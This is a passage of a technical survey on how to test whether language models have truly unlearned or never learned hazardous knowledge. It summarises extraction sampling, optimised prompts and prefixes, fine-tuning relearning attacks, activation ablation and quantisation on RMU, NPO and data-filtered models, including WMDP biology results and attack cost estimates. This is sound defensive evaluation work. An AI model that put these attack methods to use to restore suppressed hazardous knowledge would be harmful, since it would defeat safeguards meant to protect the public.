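Average leakage can hide leaks that greedy decoding misses. NPO's average on TOFU was 19.0% under greedy decoding and 20.5% under random sampling. But on the questions that had seemed safe under greedy decoding, an average of 10.7% of sampled answers leaked. The overall average barely rose because the questions that had leaked under greedy decoding leaked in only 62.4% of samples.

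Extraction results also depend on the sampling settings. One common setting, top-p, restricts the model to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. With that total at 20%, leakage on TOFU barely rose with more samples, while at 100% it rose steeply. A test at 20% is relevant to a service that enforces this limit, but not to an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can change the setting.

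Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *REBEL*, took up to 1,000 samples per question on the same TOFU task. For SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, the share of questions with a leak rose from 2% when each question was asked once, in the ordinary way, to 45%. They describe the repeated samples as using their own attack prompt, so the rise may not come from repetition alone. For GradDiff, the share reached only 1.75% after 1,000 samples, far below the 83.5% that the other study found after 128. The two teams used different unlearned models and different judges, and a developer can't assume that a result for one GradDiff model holds for another.

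### The shortest prompt that produces a passage

The opening of a passage may not be the best prompt for extracting it, especially if the developer trained the model not to continue from there. But if the tester can use any prompt, extraction becomes too easy, since a prompt could contain the passage and ask the model to repeat it.

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, solve this by limiting the prompt's length. For a passage *y*, let *x\** be the shortest prompt that makes the model produce *y* exactly under greedy decoding. The adversarial compression ratio is the length of the passage divided by the length of that prompt, both in tokens:

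ACR = |y| / |x\*|

A 30-token passage that the model produces from a 6-token prompt has a ratio of 5. The researchers count a passage as memorised if the ratio is above 1, reasoning that when the prompt is shorter than the passage, the rest must come from the weights. Predictable text is again an exception, since the short prompt "count from 1 to 1000" produces a very long output.

Nobody can check every possible prompt, so the researchers use an automated search. It may miss the shortest prompt that produces the target, in which case the true ratio is higher than the measured one. As controls, they tried 100 random strings and a set of news sentences published after the models' training, and never found a prompt shorter than the target. Pythia 1.4B had a ratio above 1 for 47% of the famous quotations tested.

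The best-known use of the test is on a Llama 2 chat model fine-tuned to unlearn the Harry Potter books, as described in *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023). Asked who Harry Potter was, the altered model described a British actor, writer and director. Schwarzschild and colleagues report that optimised prompts could still elicit 50% of their Harry Potter texts, compared with 57% before unlearning. Their main text calls these elicited answers, but their chart caption calls them compressible texts. The altered model also answered questions about the books correctly in Russian.

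*Alpaca against Vicuna* (2024) tested the same model on 300 passages from the books. Standard prompts based on the passages' openings produced text that overlapped 10.2% with the originals, and optimised prompts raised this to 23.6%. A tester who used only the standard prompts would have underestimated how much the model could reproduce.

The 50% shows that unlearning had barely reduced what a well-chosen prompt could extract from the model. It doesn't measure how much influence the books themselves still had, because neither experiment included a model retrained without them. Such a model would probably still know many of the famous lines from other websites.

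### Extraction and membership inference can disagree

Extraction and membership inference are both meant to detect memorisation, and attackers sometimes combine them. They generate a lot of text, then use membership inference to pick out the parts most likely to be real training data. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) benchmark this procedure in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*.

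The large-scale membership inference study by Hayes and colleagues, covered in the previous section, found no correlation between how well membership inference worked on a document and how easily the document could be extracted. The researchers calculated how easily a 140-million-parameter model would reproduce each of the 1,000 documents their attack ranked highest. The model was not meaningfully likely to reproduce any of the training documents among them. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 samples for a 90% chance of being reproduced. The comparison covered one small model and only documents that membership inference had ranked highly, so it does not show how well membership inference would do on passages that are easy to extract.

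Conversely, a model can pass a membership inference test and still produce deleted text. Liu and colleagues retrained their model without the deleted copies, so no membership inference attack can distinguish it from a model trained without them, but it still completed 40% of the deleted text. A developer who needs to show both that a document's influence is gone and that users cannot get its text therefore has to test for both membership inference and extraction.

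### The scope of a failed extraction

Most training text is hard to extract even before unlearning. Greedy decoding extracted only 3% of the emails from Pythia 12B, so if a developer unlearned a random email and the model then failed to complete it, that would be almost no evidence of removal. A better test uses passages that the original model completes, so that the original serves as a positive control for the attack. The tester can then compare *q* for each passage in the original model, the unlearned model and, if possible, a retrained baseline.

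A pass covers only the passages, prompts, sampling settings and number of samples in the test. The chance of extracting at least one passage also grows with the number of passages. Suppose each of 500 forgotten passages has a probability *q* of at most one in a million of being extracted in a single sample. An attacker who draws 1,000 samples for each passage could still have up to a 39% chance of extracting at least one.

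Passing a word-for-word extraction test also doesn't show that a model lacks knowledge it can put in other words. When Schwarzschild and colleagues paraphrased their famous quotations, the share with a compression ratio above 1 fell from 47% to 11%, although the meaning was much the same. The test suits passwords and copyrighted pages, where the developer has to protect the exact wording, but a model that cannot recite any sentence of a virology paper may still be able to explain the paper's method step by step.

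## Fine-tuning and optimised prompts as tests of unlearned knowledge

Unlearning may suppress knowledge in a model's answers without removing it from the model, so testers try to reverse the suppression. Some fine-tune the model briefly, while others search for a string of text that changes its answers when placed before a question.

Fine-tuning and optimised prompts can both put knowledge into a model as well as bring out knowledge it already has. How quickly a model relearns the forgotten material does not settle which has happened because, as Deeb and Roger point out, nobody knows how few training steps would show that the model had kept the knowledge.

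### Retraining on some facts and testing others

By Deeb and Roger's definition, an unlearned model lacks a fact only if its weights have zero mutual information with the answer. Nobody can calculate that for billions of weights, so they estimate it with a test designed to keep teaching and recovery apart:

1. Choose facts that the model knows and that give no clue to one another.
2. Split them at random into two sets, T and V.
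3. Unlearn both sets.
4. Retrain the unlearned model on T.
5. Test it on V.

For example, T might include the release of Pac-Man in 1980, and V might include Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain in 1975. The second fact can't be inferred from the first, so if retraining on facts like the first restores facts like the second, the weights must still have held them after unlearning. This can happen because the developer unlearned both sets in the same way, so retraining that undoes the suppression of T may also undo the suppression of V.

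A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, makes the reasoning exact. Write θ_u for the unlearned weights and θ′ for the weights after retraining. Retraining produces θ′ from θ_u, T and some random numbers unrelated to V, so:

I(θ′; V) ≤ I(T; V) + I(θ_u; V | T)

The first term on the right is the information T contains about V, and the second is the information the unlearned weights add. If the facts are independent, the first term is zero, so any information the retrained model contains about V came from the unlearned weights.

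Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using four collections of facts. The first covered the years of twentieth-century events, and the second drew on general-knowledge exam questions. The third came from WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice benchmark on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They kept 785 of its questions, discarding most of those on biology and cybersecurity because many relied on the same information or tested a skill. The fourth was the birth years of invented people, which they first had to teach the model. In each collection, T had 628 questions and V had 157.

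They used plain sentences to unlearn the facts, but four-option multiple-choice questions to retrain and test the model. They tried three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference (the GradDiff of the previous section), and training on wrong answers. In the main comparison, they limited the loss of accuracy on other material to at most 5%.

Their measure is the recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T)

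The original model needs the same retraining as the unlearned one, because practice on the question format can raise a score by itself. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to a model that had unlearned hazardous biology by gradient ascent. That model scored 69.0% after retraining, while the original model scored 64.0% without retraining. Dividing the first score by the second would give a recovery rate of 108%.

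The figure of at least 88% given earlier is a recovery rate for facts from the original training. On the event years, retraining still brought back much of the forgotten material even when RMU was strong enough to reduce the model's accuracy on material it was meant to keep to 25%, the level of guessing.

### Allowing for guesses

A recovery rate of 88% does not mean that 88% of the knowledge was still there. Suppose the original model scores 60% after retraining and the unlearned model scores 52.8%, which is a rate of 88%. A model that knew nothing would get 25% by guessing, for a rate of 42%. A stricter measure subtracts the score of a model that never learned the facts:

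(A_unlearned − A_never) / (A_original − A_never)

All three models get the same retraining. With A_never at 25%, the ratio in the example is 27.8/35, or 79%, so most of the knowledge was still in the weights.

Deeb and Roger report results for a never-trained model only on the invented birthdays, where its best score after retraining was 31.2%. The excess over the 25% expected from guessing might mean that the questions reveal something about the answers, but the method of scoring could also explain it. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, checked the model after each of six passes through T, and kept the best result. With 157 questions, a guesser's score varies by about 3.5 percentage points from run to run, so the best of 36 scores will usually be above 25%. The never-trained model therefore needs the same search for the best settings as the unlearned one.

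The birthdays also gave a different result from the other facts. The recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. If the original model scored close to 100%, the never-trained model's score of 31.2% would correspond to a recovery rate of about 31%, so little knowledge seems to have survived those two methods. An earlier draft had reached the opposite conclusion about them because a few invented names appeared twice with different birthdays. Once Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared.

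They also built a positive control. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%, then applied unlearning to only the second half, so the first half must still have contained the facts. Accuracy fell to 35% after unlearning and rose to 83% after retraining. The attack can therefore recover at least one kind of hidden knowledge, which makes its failure on the ordinary birthday models more informative.

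Invented facts make it easy to get a control model that never learned them, but they may be a poor guide to real facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that brief fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make facts taught that way easier to remove than facts from pretraining. To show that virology knowledge is gone, a developer has to test the virology the model learned in pretraining, where a control model never trained on the material is hardest to get.

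### Recovery from ten examples

Fine-tuning can also avoid teaching the answers if it uses too little data to teach much. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested a public version of the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr that had been trained with RMU to unlearn hazardous biology. Unlearning had cut its accuracy on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on five examples raised it to 62.4%.

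The five examples came from the forget set, so they could have taught the model a few answers. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes them as retain-set examples, but the original table lists them as forget-set examples. A separate run with ten examples from the retain set is better evidence. Accuracy rose to 61.6%, a gain of about 400 correct answers, and general knowledge scores changed by less than two points. The ten examples exclude the hazardous material, so they can't contain the answers to 400 questions about it.

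The table gives the accuracy of three protected models under several attacks. NPO, from the previous section, is the unlearning method that makes the answers a model is meant to forget less likely. Łucki and colleagues trained the third model to refuse hazardous questions using DPO, a common method, as an example of ordinary safety training.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
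| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Optimised prefix | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Cancelling one direction of activity per layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

The last attack does not change the weights. Łucki and colleagues compared the internal activity of the protected and original models, found the main direction in which they differed at each layer, and cancelled it while the model answered. For RMU, this restored all the unlearned knowledge. A tester who only read answers from intermediate layers would have ranked RMU as the safest of the three, but it lost the most protection to fine-tuning.

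Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, offer an explanation of why unrelated text can restore forgotten facts. They found that an unlearning step aimed at "The capital of France is Paris" weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much as it weakened the target fact. Much of the damage was to something the two facts share, such as the idea of a capital. Any text that uses the shared idea can repair it, and the Paris fact then becomes usable again because unlearning had barely touched the part specific to it.

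Some of the recovered accuracy may come from better guessing. RMU disrupts a model's activity whenever it detects a hazardous topic, so the model can't make the informed guesses that a model never trained on the topic could. Sondej and Yang suspect that this matters for WMDP, where the correct answer is often the longest option. Among 21 cybersecurity questions on which fine-tuning raised accuracy, the correct answer was the longest 52% of the time, compared with 14% for seven other questions. The samples are small, but the suspicion is reasonable. Even if guessing could score 40% on the biology questions, the ten examples would have restored 21.6 of the 24.4 points above that score.

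### Testing whether the questions are independent

Feng and colleagues argue that many tests of this kind are inconclusive because the tester may be teaching the model. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the invented authors in TOFU, ten for each author, and fine-tuned a small model, Phi-1.5, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 predates TOFU, so it could not have known anything about these authors, yet its accuracy on questions outside the training set rose significantly.

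In the notation above, I(T; V) was not zero. The invented authors may share patterns, or the correct options may have a recognisable style. With ten questions per author, a random split would also put questions about the same author on both sides, so one question could help the model answer another. A tester who saw the same gain in an unlearned model might wrongly conclude that unlearning had left the knowledge in the model.

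The experiment shows that testers have to check independence, but it does not overturn Deeb and Roger's main result. Their options for Juan Carlos were 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978, so clever guessing would help little. Testing a model never trained on the facts would be a better check than inspecting the questions, but they reported no such test for three of their four collections.

A tester who can't afford to retrain a large model can instead use one trained before the facts were published, as Feng and colleagues did. For virology, a model whose developers filtered the subject out of its training data would be a closer match. Neither model is identical to the target, so a small difference in scores would prove little.

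If an unlearned model recovers far more of the knowledge than such a control does, the claim that its weights lack the knowledge is false. The result does not show which documents the knowledge came from, or that someone who can only type questions could extract it.

### Tests that add no knowledge of the subject

A tester can also disturb a model without giving it any relevant data. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) compares twelve unlearning methods under several such disturbances, including quantisation, which rounds a model's weights to save memory. On a benchmark about forgetting the contents of books, a model unlearned with NPO had a knowledge score of 2.1 at full precision. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the score to 30.3. Rounding adds no information about the books, so the knowledge must have been in the weights already.

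If the same test fails to recover knowledge, that is much weaker evidence about what the model still knows. Rounding barely changed RMU's score on WMDP biology, from 27% to 26%, although fine-tuning easily recovers the hidden knowledge.

Fan and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on unrelated tasks, including school mathematics and judging the sentiment of sentences. This weakened unlearning too, though less than fine-tuning on the forget set did. The forget-set attack used 100 steps of four examples each, so part of its larger effect may come from teaching the models hazardous material again rather than recovering what they had kept. The unrelated tasks are therefore a better test of what the weights contain. The distinction may not matter for a claim about what an attacker could achieve, since an attacker doesn't care where the answer came from.

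The fine-tuning data and test format can also change which unlearning method looks best. NPO and similar methods generally resisted fine-tuning on the forget set better than RMU did, but NPO did worse than RMU on multiple-choice tests after fine-tuning on unrelated data.

### A prefix with room for the answers

A prompt can supply answers to a model even though, unlike fine-tuning, it leaves the weights unchanged. Łucki and colleagues used an automated search to optimise a 100-token prefix to make the RMU model answer six biology questions correctly. Placing that prefix before every question in the benchmark raised accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9%.

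Feng and colleagues calculate that such a string has room for all the answers it produced. The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so the prefix can hold:

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

An answer with four options takes two bits. For 55% of about 1,300 questions, they put the amount needed at:

1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

They conclude that the prefix may have supplied the answers, so the test can't show that the model knew them.

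The second figure is too high because it doesn't account for guessing. A string that held the answers to 40% of the questions would also give 55% accuracy, since guesses would get a quarter of the rest right. Storing those answers takes 1,040 bits, and the theoretical minimum for 55% accuracy is about 380 bits. The prefix therefore has even more spare capacity than Feng and colleagues claim.

Although the prefix had room for the answers, it didn't necessarily contain them. The search used only six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. Any other information about the benchmark in the prefix had to come from the two models used in the search. One was the unlearned model, and the test is meant to find any knowledge that came from it. The other was the original model, which was involved because the search also favoured prefixes that made the unlearned model's internal activity resemble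 the original's.

The original model knew most of the answers, so a leak was possible in principle. But its activity on a handful of biology questions is unlikely to have revealed the answers to about 300 others. The model would also have had to learn to look up each question in an apparently meaningless string, and the search did not reward that. The capacity argument would also rule out every fine-tuning attack as evidence, however harmless its data, because fine-tuning adjusts enough parameters to store the whole benchmark many times over. The information available to the tester's procedure limits how much it can teach the model.

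To support their argument, Feng and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorised them. They then used seven of the questions to optimise a prefix on this model, and gave the prefix to the original model, from before this training. The original model's accuracy on the whole benchmark rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, or about 177 more correct answers.

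Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that a prefix can inject knowledge. That is possible, because the search for the prefix used a model that had memorised every answer. But the unaltered model may already have contained more of the knowledge than its 39.9% accuracy indicated, and the prefix may have helped it choose the right letter. Feng and colleagues report no control for this. One control would be to optimise a prefix on the unaltered model alone, with the same seven questions. If accuracy rose as much, outside knowledge would not be needed to explain the gain.

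A second control would repeat the experiment with invented facts. The unaltered model could not know them, so any score above chance would have to come from the prefix, unless the questions contained clues. Without these controls, the experiment shows that a prefix can raise a score by 14 points, but not what information the prefix contained.

A tester can prevent the possible leak by optimising the prefix without using the original model. Feng and colleagues recommend that testers disclose an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the attack can add. Prefix length is a crude basis for this limit. A better budget would list everything the search had access to: the number of questions, whether it had their answers, and which other models it used.

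### Letters, sentences and free answers

Feng and colleagues' objection about question formats is harder to answer. A tester can score a multiple-choice question by the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, or by the full answer to which it does. Fine-tuning tended to restore the original model's accuracy on letters but did not restore it on full answers, particularly for NPO. With the optimised prefix, the RMU model scored 53.9% on letters but only 26.3% when it had to write its own answer.

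The format of the fine-tuning data matters too. Feng and colleagues unlearned one model with multiple-choice questions and another with scientific papers, then retrained each on retain-set data in both formats. Recovery tended to take fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. A tester who doesn't know how the developer unlearned the model could pick the wrong format and get a misleadingly weak result. Deeb and Roger still recovered knowledge when unlearning used sentences and retraining used questions, but their T and V questions shared a format.

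Picking the right letter on a multiple-choice question is still evidence of knowledge. If the facts are independent and the model beats a never-trained control, its weights contain information about the answers, even if it can't write them out, so the claim that the knowledge is absent is false. A claim about what an attacker can get is different, because someone who wants virology instructions needs the model to write them. For that claim, the 26.3% score on free answers is more informative than the 53.9% score on multiple choice.

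Free answers can mislead too, because a model may fail to give the correct fact when it has lost the general ability to write answers. Fan and colleagues used a separate model to judge whether each written answer contained the correct fact. The original Llama model's answers did so 70% of the time, compared with 16% after RMU and 2% after NPO. However, in the example they print, the NPO model answered a virology question by repeating a meaningless string, and it also did much worse than the RMU model on general tasks that required written answers. The tester should therefore ask for free answers on harmless subjects as well.

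Using several formats also guards against a developer reporting only the one that makes an unlearning method look best. Feng and colleagues searched for short additions to the prompt that would make a model give the correct answer, and compared how often these succeeded in three formats. Unlearning slightly reduced the success rate when the model chose among four letters, and reduced it much more when the correct letter had to be the most likely of all possible next tokens. When the model had to write the answer, RMU reduced the success rate, but NPO tended to increase it.

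### Unlearning methods that resist retraining

Most older unlearning methods fail the retraining test. Some newer methods do much better, but the literature up to mid-2026 offers no general solution. None of the method families that *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reviews produces a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set.

Sondej and Yang based their method, CIR, on their explanation of why unlearning fails. Before each unlearning step, CIR identifies patterns of internal activity that are common across many texts and removes them from the calculation, so that the step acts mainly on what is specific to the fact being unlearned. They also stop unlearning as soon as the model's error on ordinary text has risen by 0.1%. In 50 unlearning runs, fine-tuning never raised accuracy above its level when the error reached that threshold, so forgetting before that point lasted.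 Later forgetting was usually reversible.

Xiao and colleagues measured where unlearning acts inside a model by dividing the model's internal activity into components and ranking them by how much each varies across texts. Existing methods mostly changed the few components that vary most, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of those changes. Their method, MCU, excludes these components from the unlearning objective so that unlearning changes the ones that vary less.

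They then ran Deeb and Roger's test on Llama 3.1 8B. Each table cell gives accuracy on V before and after retraining on T. MLP Breaking is Sondej and Yang's basic unlearning objective, which makes the outputs of some of the model's layers differ from the originals.

| Model | Cybersecurity | Biology | Event years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before any retraining | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
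| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

With both additions, retraining recovered very little, and the model's general knowledge scores stayed within about one point of the original's. The method also resisted a stronger attacker who has the original model and trains the unlearned one to imitate the original's internal activity on T. After that attack, accuracy on V was 28.7% for cybersecurity and 28.0% for biology. The same attack returned a model unlearned by gradient ascent to 58.6% and 64.7%, so it can recover hidden knowledge when an unlearning method leaves that knowledge easy to reach.

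The improvement over the older methods is too large to be chance, but the smaller differences are less certain. The biology collection has 144 questions, so V has about 29, each worth about 3.4 points. MCU's advantage over CIR alone in biology is 3.3 points, or about one question, although MCU also scored lower after retraining on the other two collections. Xiao and colleagues don't report the original model's score after the same retraining, so nobody can calculate recovery rates to compare with Deeb and Roger's 88%.

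These low scores are weaker evidence of removal than they look, because Xiao and colleagues designed MCU to resist this kind of retraining. In their simplified mathematical model, the share of the change that retraining reverses in component *k* after *n* steps is about:

1 − exp(−c σ_k² n)

Here σ_k² is the component's variance and *c* is a constant. If retraining reverses 90% of the change to a large component in ten steps, it needs 1,000 steps to do the same for a component with a hundredth of the variance. By this formula, moving unlearning to the smaller components slows recovery but doesn't prevent it. Xiao and colleagues also argue that even unlimited retraining would fail, because the smaller components encode details specific to each fact, and training on other facts gives no consistent signal about them. That argument applies to attackers who train on related facts, and it doesn't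 show that the weights no longer contain the answers.

RepNoise, an earlier method designed to resist fine-tuning, adds noise to a model's internal representation of harmful material. By searching more widely over learning rates and training lengths, Deeb and Roger recovered as much accuracy from a RepNoise model as they got by fine-tuning the original model. They also cite evidence that another such method, TAR, fails against fine-tuning that adjusts only a small number of added parameters. A developer who reports that a model resisted retraining should therefore state how many settings the testers tried, and should let them design new attacks for the particular unlearning method.

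Deeb and Roger also point out that their test could miss knowledge entirely if each fact were hidden in a different place in the model, because recovering the facts in T might then not help recover those in V. Their positive control does not cover this case, because it used one half of the model to hide all the birthdays. A more demanding control would hide the facts separately, and a developer could then report whether the attack recovered them.

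The test also works only for knowledge that a tester can split into independent facts. Practical virology includes skills such as planning an experiment and working out why it failed, and practising one task helps with the next. If retraining on half the tasks improved performance on the other half, the tester couldn't tell whether the skill had been hidden in the model or the model had just learned it. A null result on 157 separate facts therefore supports a claim about facts of that kind, at the attack budget tested, but doesn't test the skills.

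## Fine-tuning attacks as tests of data filtering

A developer who filters virology out of the training data can report exactly how many documents the filter removed. That number shows that the filter ran, but the model may still have learned virology from documents the filter missed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) notes that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from English documents that occasionally contained a few French words. A canary check can show whether marked papers got past the filter, but it doesn't measure what the model knows about virology.

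For an open-weight model, the developer also needs to know whether someone could put the filtered knowledge back by fine-tuning. A fine-tuning attack on a filtered model usually teaches the model that knowledge, and the tester measures how much training this takes. This differs from the recovery test for unlearned models, in which the tester tries not to teach the model the answers.

### The Deep Ignorance models

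Later studies of filtering mostly build on *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues filtered hazardous biology out of the training data in up to two stages. The first stage flags any document that contains at least two terms from a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. In the second, a small classifier screens the flagged documents and restores the harmless ones.

The strong version of the filter discards every document the blocklist flags, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The weak version filters the main pretraining data the same way but uses the classifier in the last stage of training, where it removed 4.96% of documents, compared with 9.36% for the strong version. On a labelled test set, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were irrelevant.

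O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters. The model trained without the filters serves as a positive control. It shows that the test questions can detect the knowledge, and comparing it with the filtered models shows how much of that knowledge the filters kept out.

### Removing shortcuts from the questions

The questions came from the biology part of the WMDP benchmark, where always choosing the longest answer scores 46% and random guessing scores 25%. The unfiltered model scored only 53%, so a model that knew no hazardous biology could score almost as high by choosing the longest answers. Three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw the answer options without the questions.

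O'Brien and colleagues repaired the test in two ways. They dropped the 405 questions that all three of those models had answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868. They also built a version that doesn't show the model the options. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjusts for length, and takes the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice. This format suited 1,076 of the original questions.

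| Model | All questions | The 405 shortcut questions | The other 868 | Options hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

The strongly filtered model did no better than chance when the options were hidden. The number of documents removed is a poor guide to what a model knows. The strong filter removed nearly twice as many documents as the weak one in the last stage of training, but the two models' scores differed by at most about 2.5 points on each repaired test.

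The filtered models also did much worse on the shortcut questions, which suggests that answering them takes some knowledge of biology. A model that knows virology may pick out an option that states a true fact about a virus, even without seeing the question. Dropping the shortcut questions makes the test cleaner but probably discards some evidence of real knowledge.

A filtered model might also score badly because the filter removed examples of multiple-choice tests. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 general multiple-choice questions. Both improved by about two points, so the gap remained.

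Another experiment shows that training on false information can raise test scores. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote biology papers to make them false and added them to the training data, hoping to make the models' ignorance last longer. On several tests, the models' scores rose instead. The researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit cues in the questions. A rising score during a fine-tuning attack could have the same cause.

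### The attack and its budget

For the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 24,453 biology papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. They did this four times, twice updating all the parameters and twice updating only a small added set. They report that the filtered models resisted the attack throughout. The longest attack in the ten earlier studies they surveyed ran for 3,000 steps.

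They also attacked the unfiltered model after circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful material. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. I consider this better evidence than the main attack that the filtered models lack hazardous biology knowledge, because the articles teach little of it, yet fine-tuning on them recovered it in the circuit-broken model.

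However, the main attack was small, using 0.055% as many tokens as pretraining and taking about 17 hours on two GPUs. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat the 17 hours as the total for all four runs and estimate that one run cost about $50. If the 17 hours covered only one run, that run would have cost $170 at their prices.

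Maiwald and colleagues cite 10,000 fine-tuning steps as the maximum needed to recover the lost performance, and conclude that undoing the filter would cost less than $100. But O'Brien and colleagues report that the models withstood those 10,000 steps. If so, $50 is the cost of a failed attack. A successful attack could cost more, or less if someone found a better method.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to get, and note that WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. But that figure includes the test questions, and the papers came from PubMed, a public database. The result therefore supports a claim about an attacker with a modest budget, a ready-made collection of papers and standard fine-tuning methods, but provides little evidence about a company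 or a government.

### Recovery as a function of budget

A tester can show how the result depends on the budget by plotting one against the other. Let s_F(b) be the filtered model's score after an attack with budget *b*, and s_U the unfiltered model's score. The share of the gap that the attack has closed is:

r(b) = [s_F(b) − s_F(0)] / [s_U − s_F(0)]

With the options hidden, the strongly filtered model scores 24.4% before the attack and the unfiltered model scores 36.3%. An attack that raised the filtered model to about 30.4% would have closed half the gap.

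The budget axis should be logarithmic, since attackers might spend anything from $50 to millions of dollars. The tester should try several methods and learning rates, plot the best result at each budget, and end the curve at the largest budget tested. A second curve should show the unfiltered model after the same fine-tuning, because an attacker could improve that model too. The gap between the two curves shows how much the filter still hinders the attacker.

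Small recoveries are hard to detect because each score on the 868 repaired questions has a margin of error of about three points, and the whole gap is only about nine points.

A flat curve does not justify a prediction about larger budgets. The main attack on the Deep Ignorance models went through the same papers twice, so a longer attack would need either new papers or more repetition, and the two might have different effects. Accuracy can also stay near chance while the model gradually assigns more probability to the right answers, then climb once those answers become more probable than the wrong ones. A better attack could raise accuracy at every budget.

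### Later filtering studies

Maiwald and colleagues, a team that included AISI researchers, trained protein language models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. These models predict the building blocks of a protein instead of words. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from the training data. Fine-tuning on viral proteins brought the filtered models up to the level of the unfiltered ones, both at predicting viral proteins and at predicting the effects of mutations.

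The cost rose with model size, from under $2 at 150 million parameters to between $47 and $79 at 3 billion. Recovery took up to about 0.4% as many tokens as pretraining, eight times the 0.055% that O'Brien and colleagues used. Protein models may behave differently from language models, but the comparison is a reason not to treat fine-tuning on 0.055% as a demanding test.

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and compared removing whole documents from the training data with removing only individual medical tokens. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

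Those differences shrank under attack. Rathi and Radford counted the medical tokens each model needed to match the unfiltered one. The token-filtered model needed 13 times as many as a model unlearned with RMU, but the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues had reported that filtering whole documents gave a more than tenfold advantage over methods applied after training.

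In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added a second defence to document filtering. At regular intervals during pretraining, they trained the model in reverse on some of the medical documents that the filter had removed. With filtering alone, their 1-billion-parameter model caught up with the unfiltered one after training on 100,000 tokens of medical articles. With the reverse training added, it needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many but still less than 1% of the text used in the attack on the Deep Ignorance models.

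| Study | Largest filtered model | Measure of recovery | Fine-tuning text | Result for filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Answers to test questions | 305 million tokens | Resisted |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion parameters | Predictions about viral proteins | Up to 1.4 billion tokens | Recovered |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion parameters | Predictions of medical articles | 0.10 million tokens | Recovered |

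Much of the difference between the two language-model studies probably comes from how they measured recovery. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning their style and vocabulary, whereas the test questions require particular facts. In Glarou and Jaggi's own results, too, the model with reverse training caught up on predicting articles, but with further fine-tuning it still did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone. A claim that a filter withstands a certain number of tokens therefore means little without the measure used to test it.

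A tester also cannot safely extend results from small models to large ones. Rathi and Radford, who gave larger models more pretraining data, found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues, who gave every model the same amount of pretraining data, found that larger models needed more.

### Missing knowledge and slow relearning

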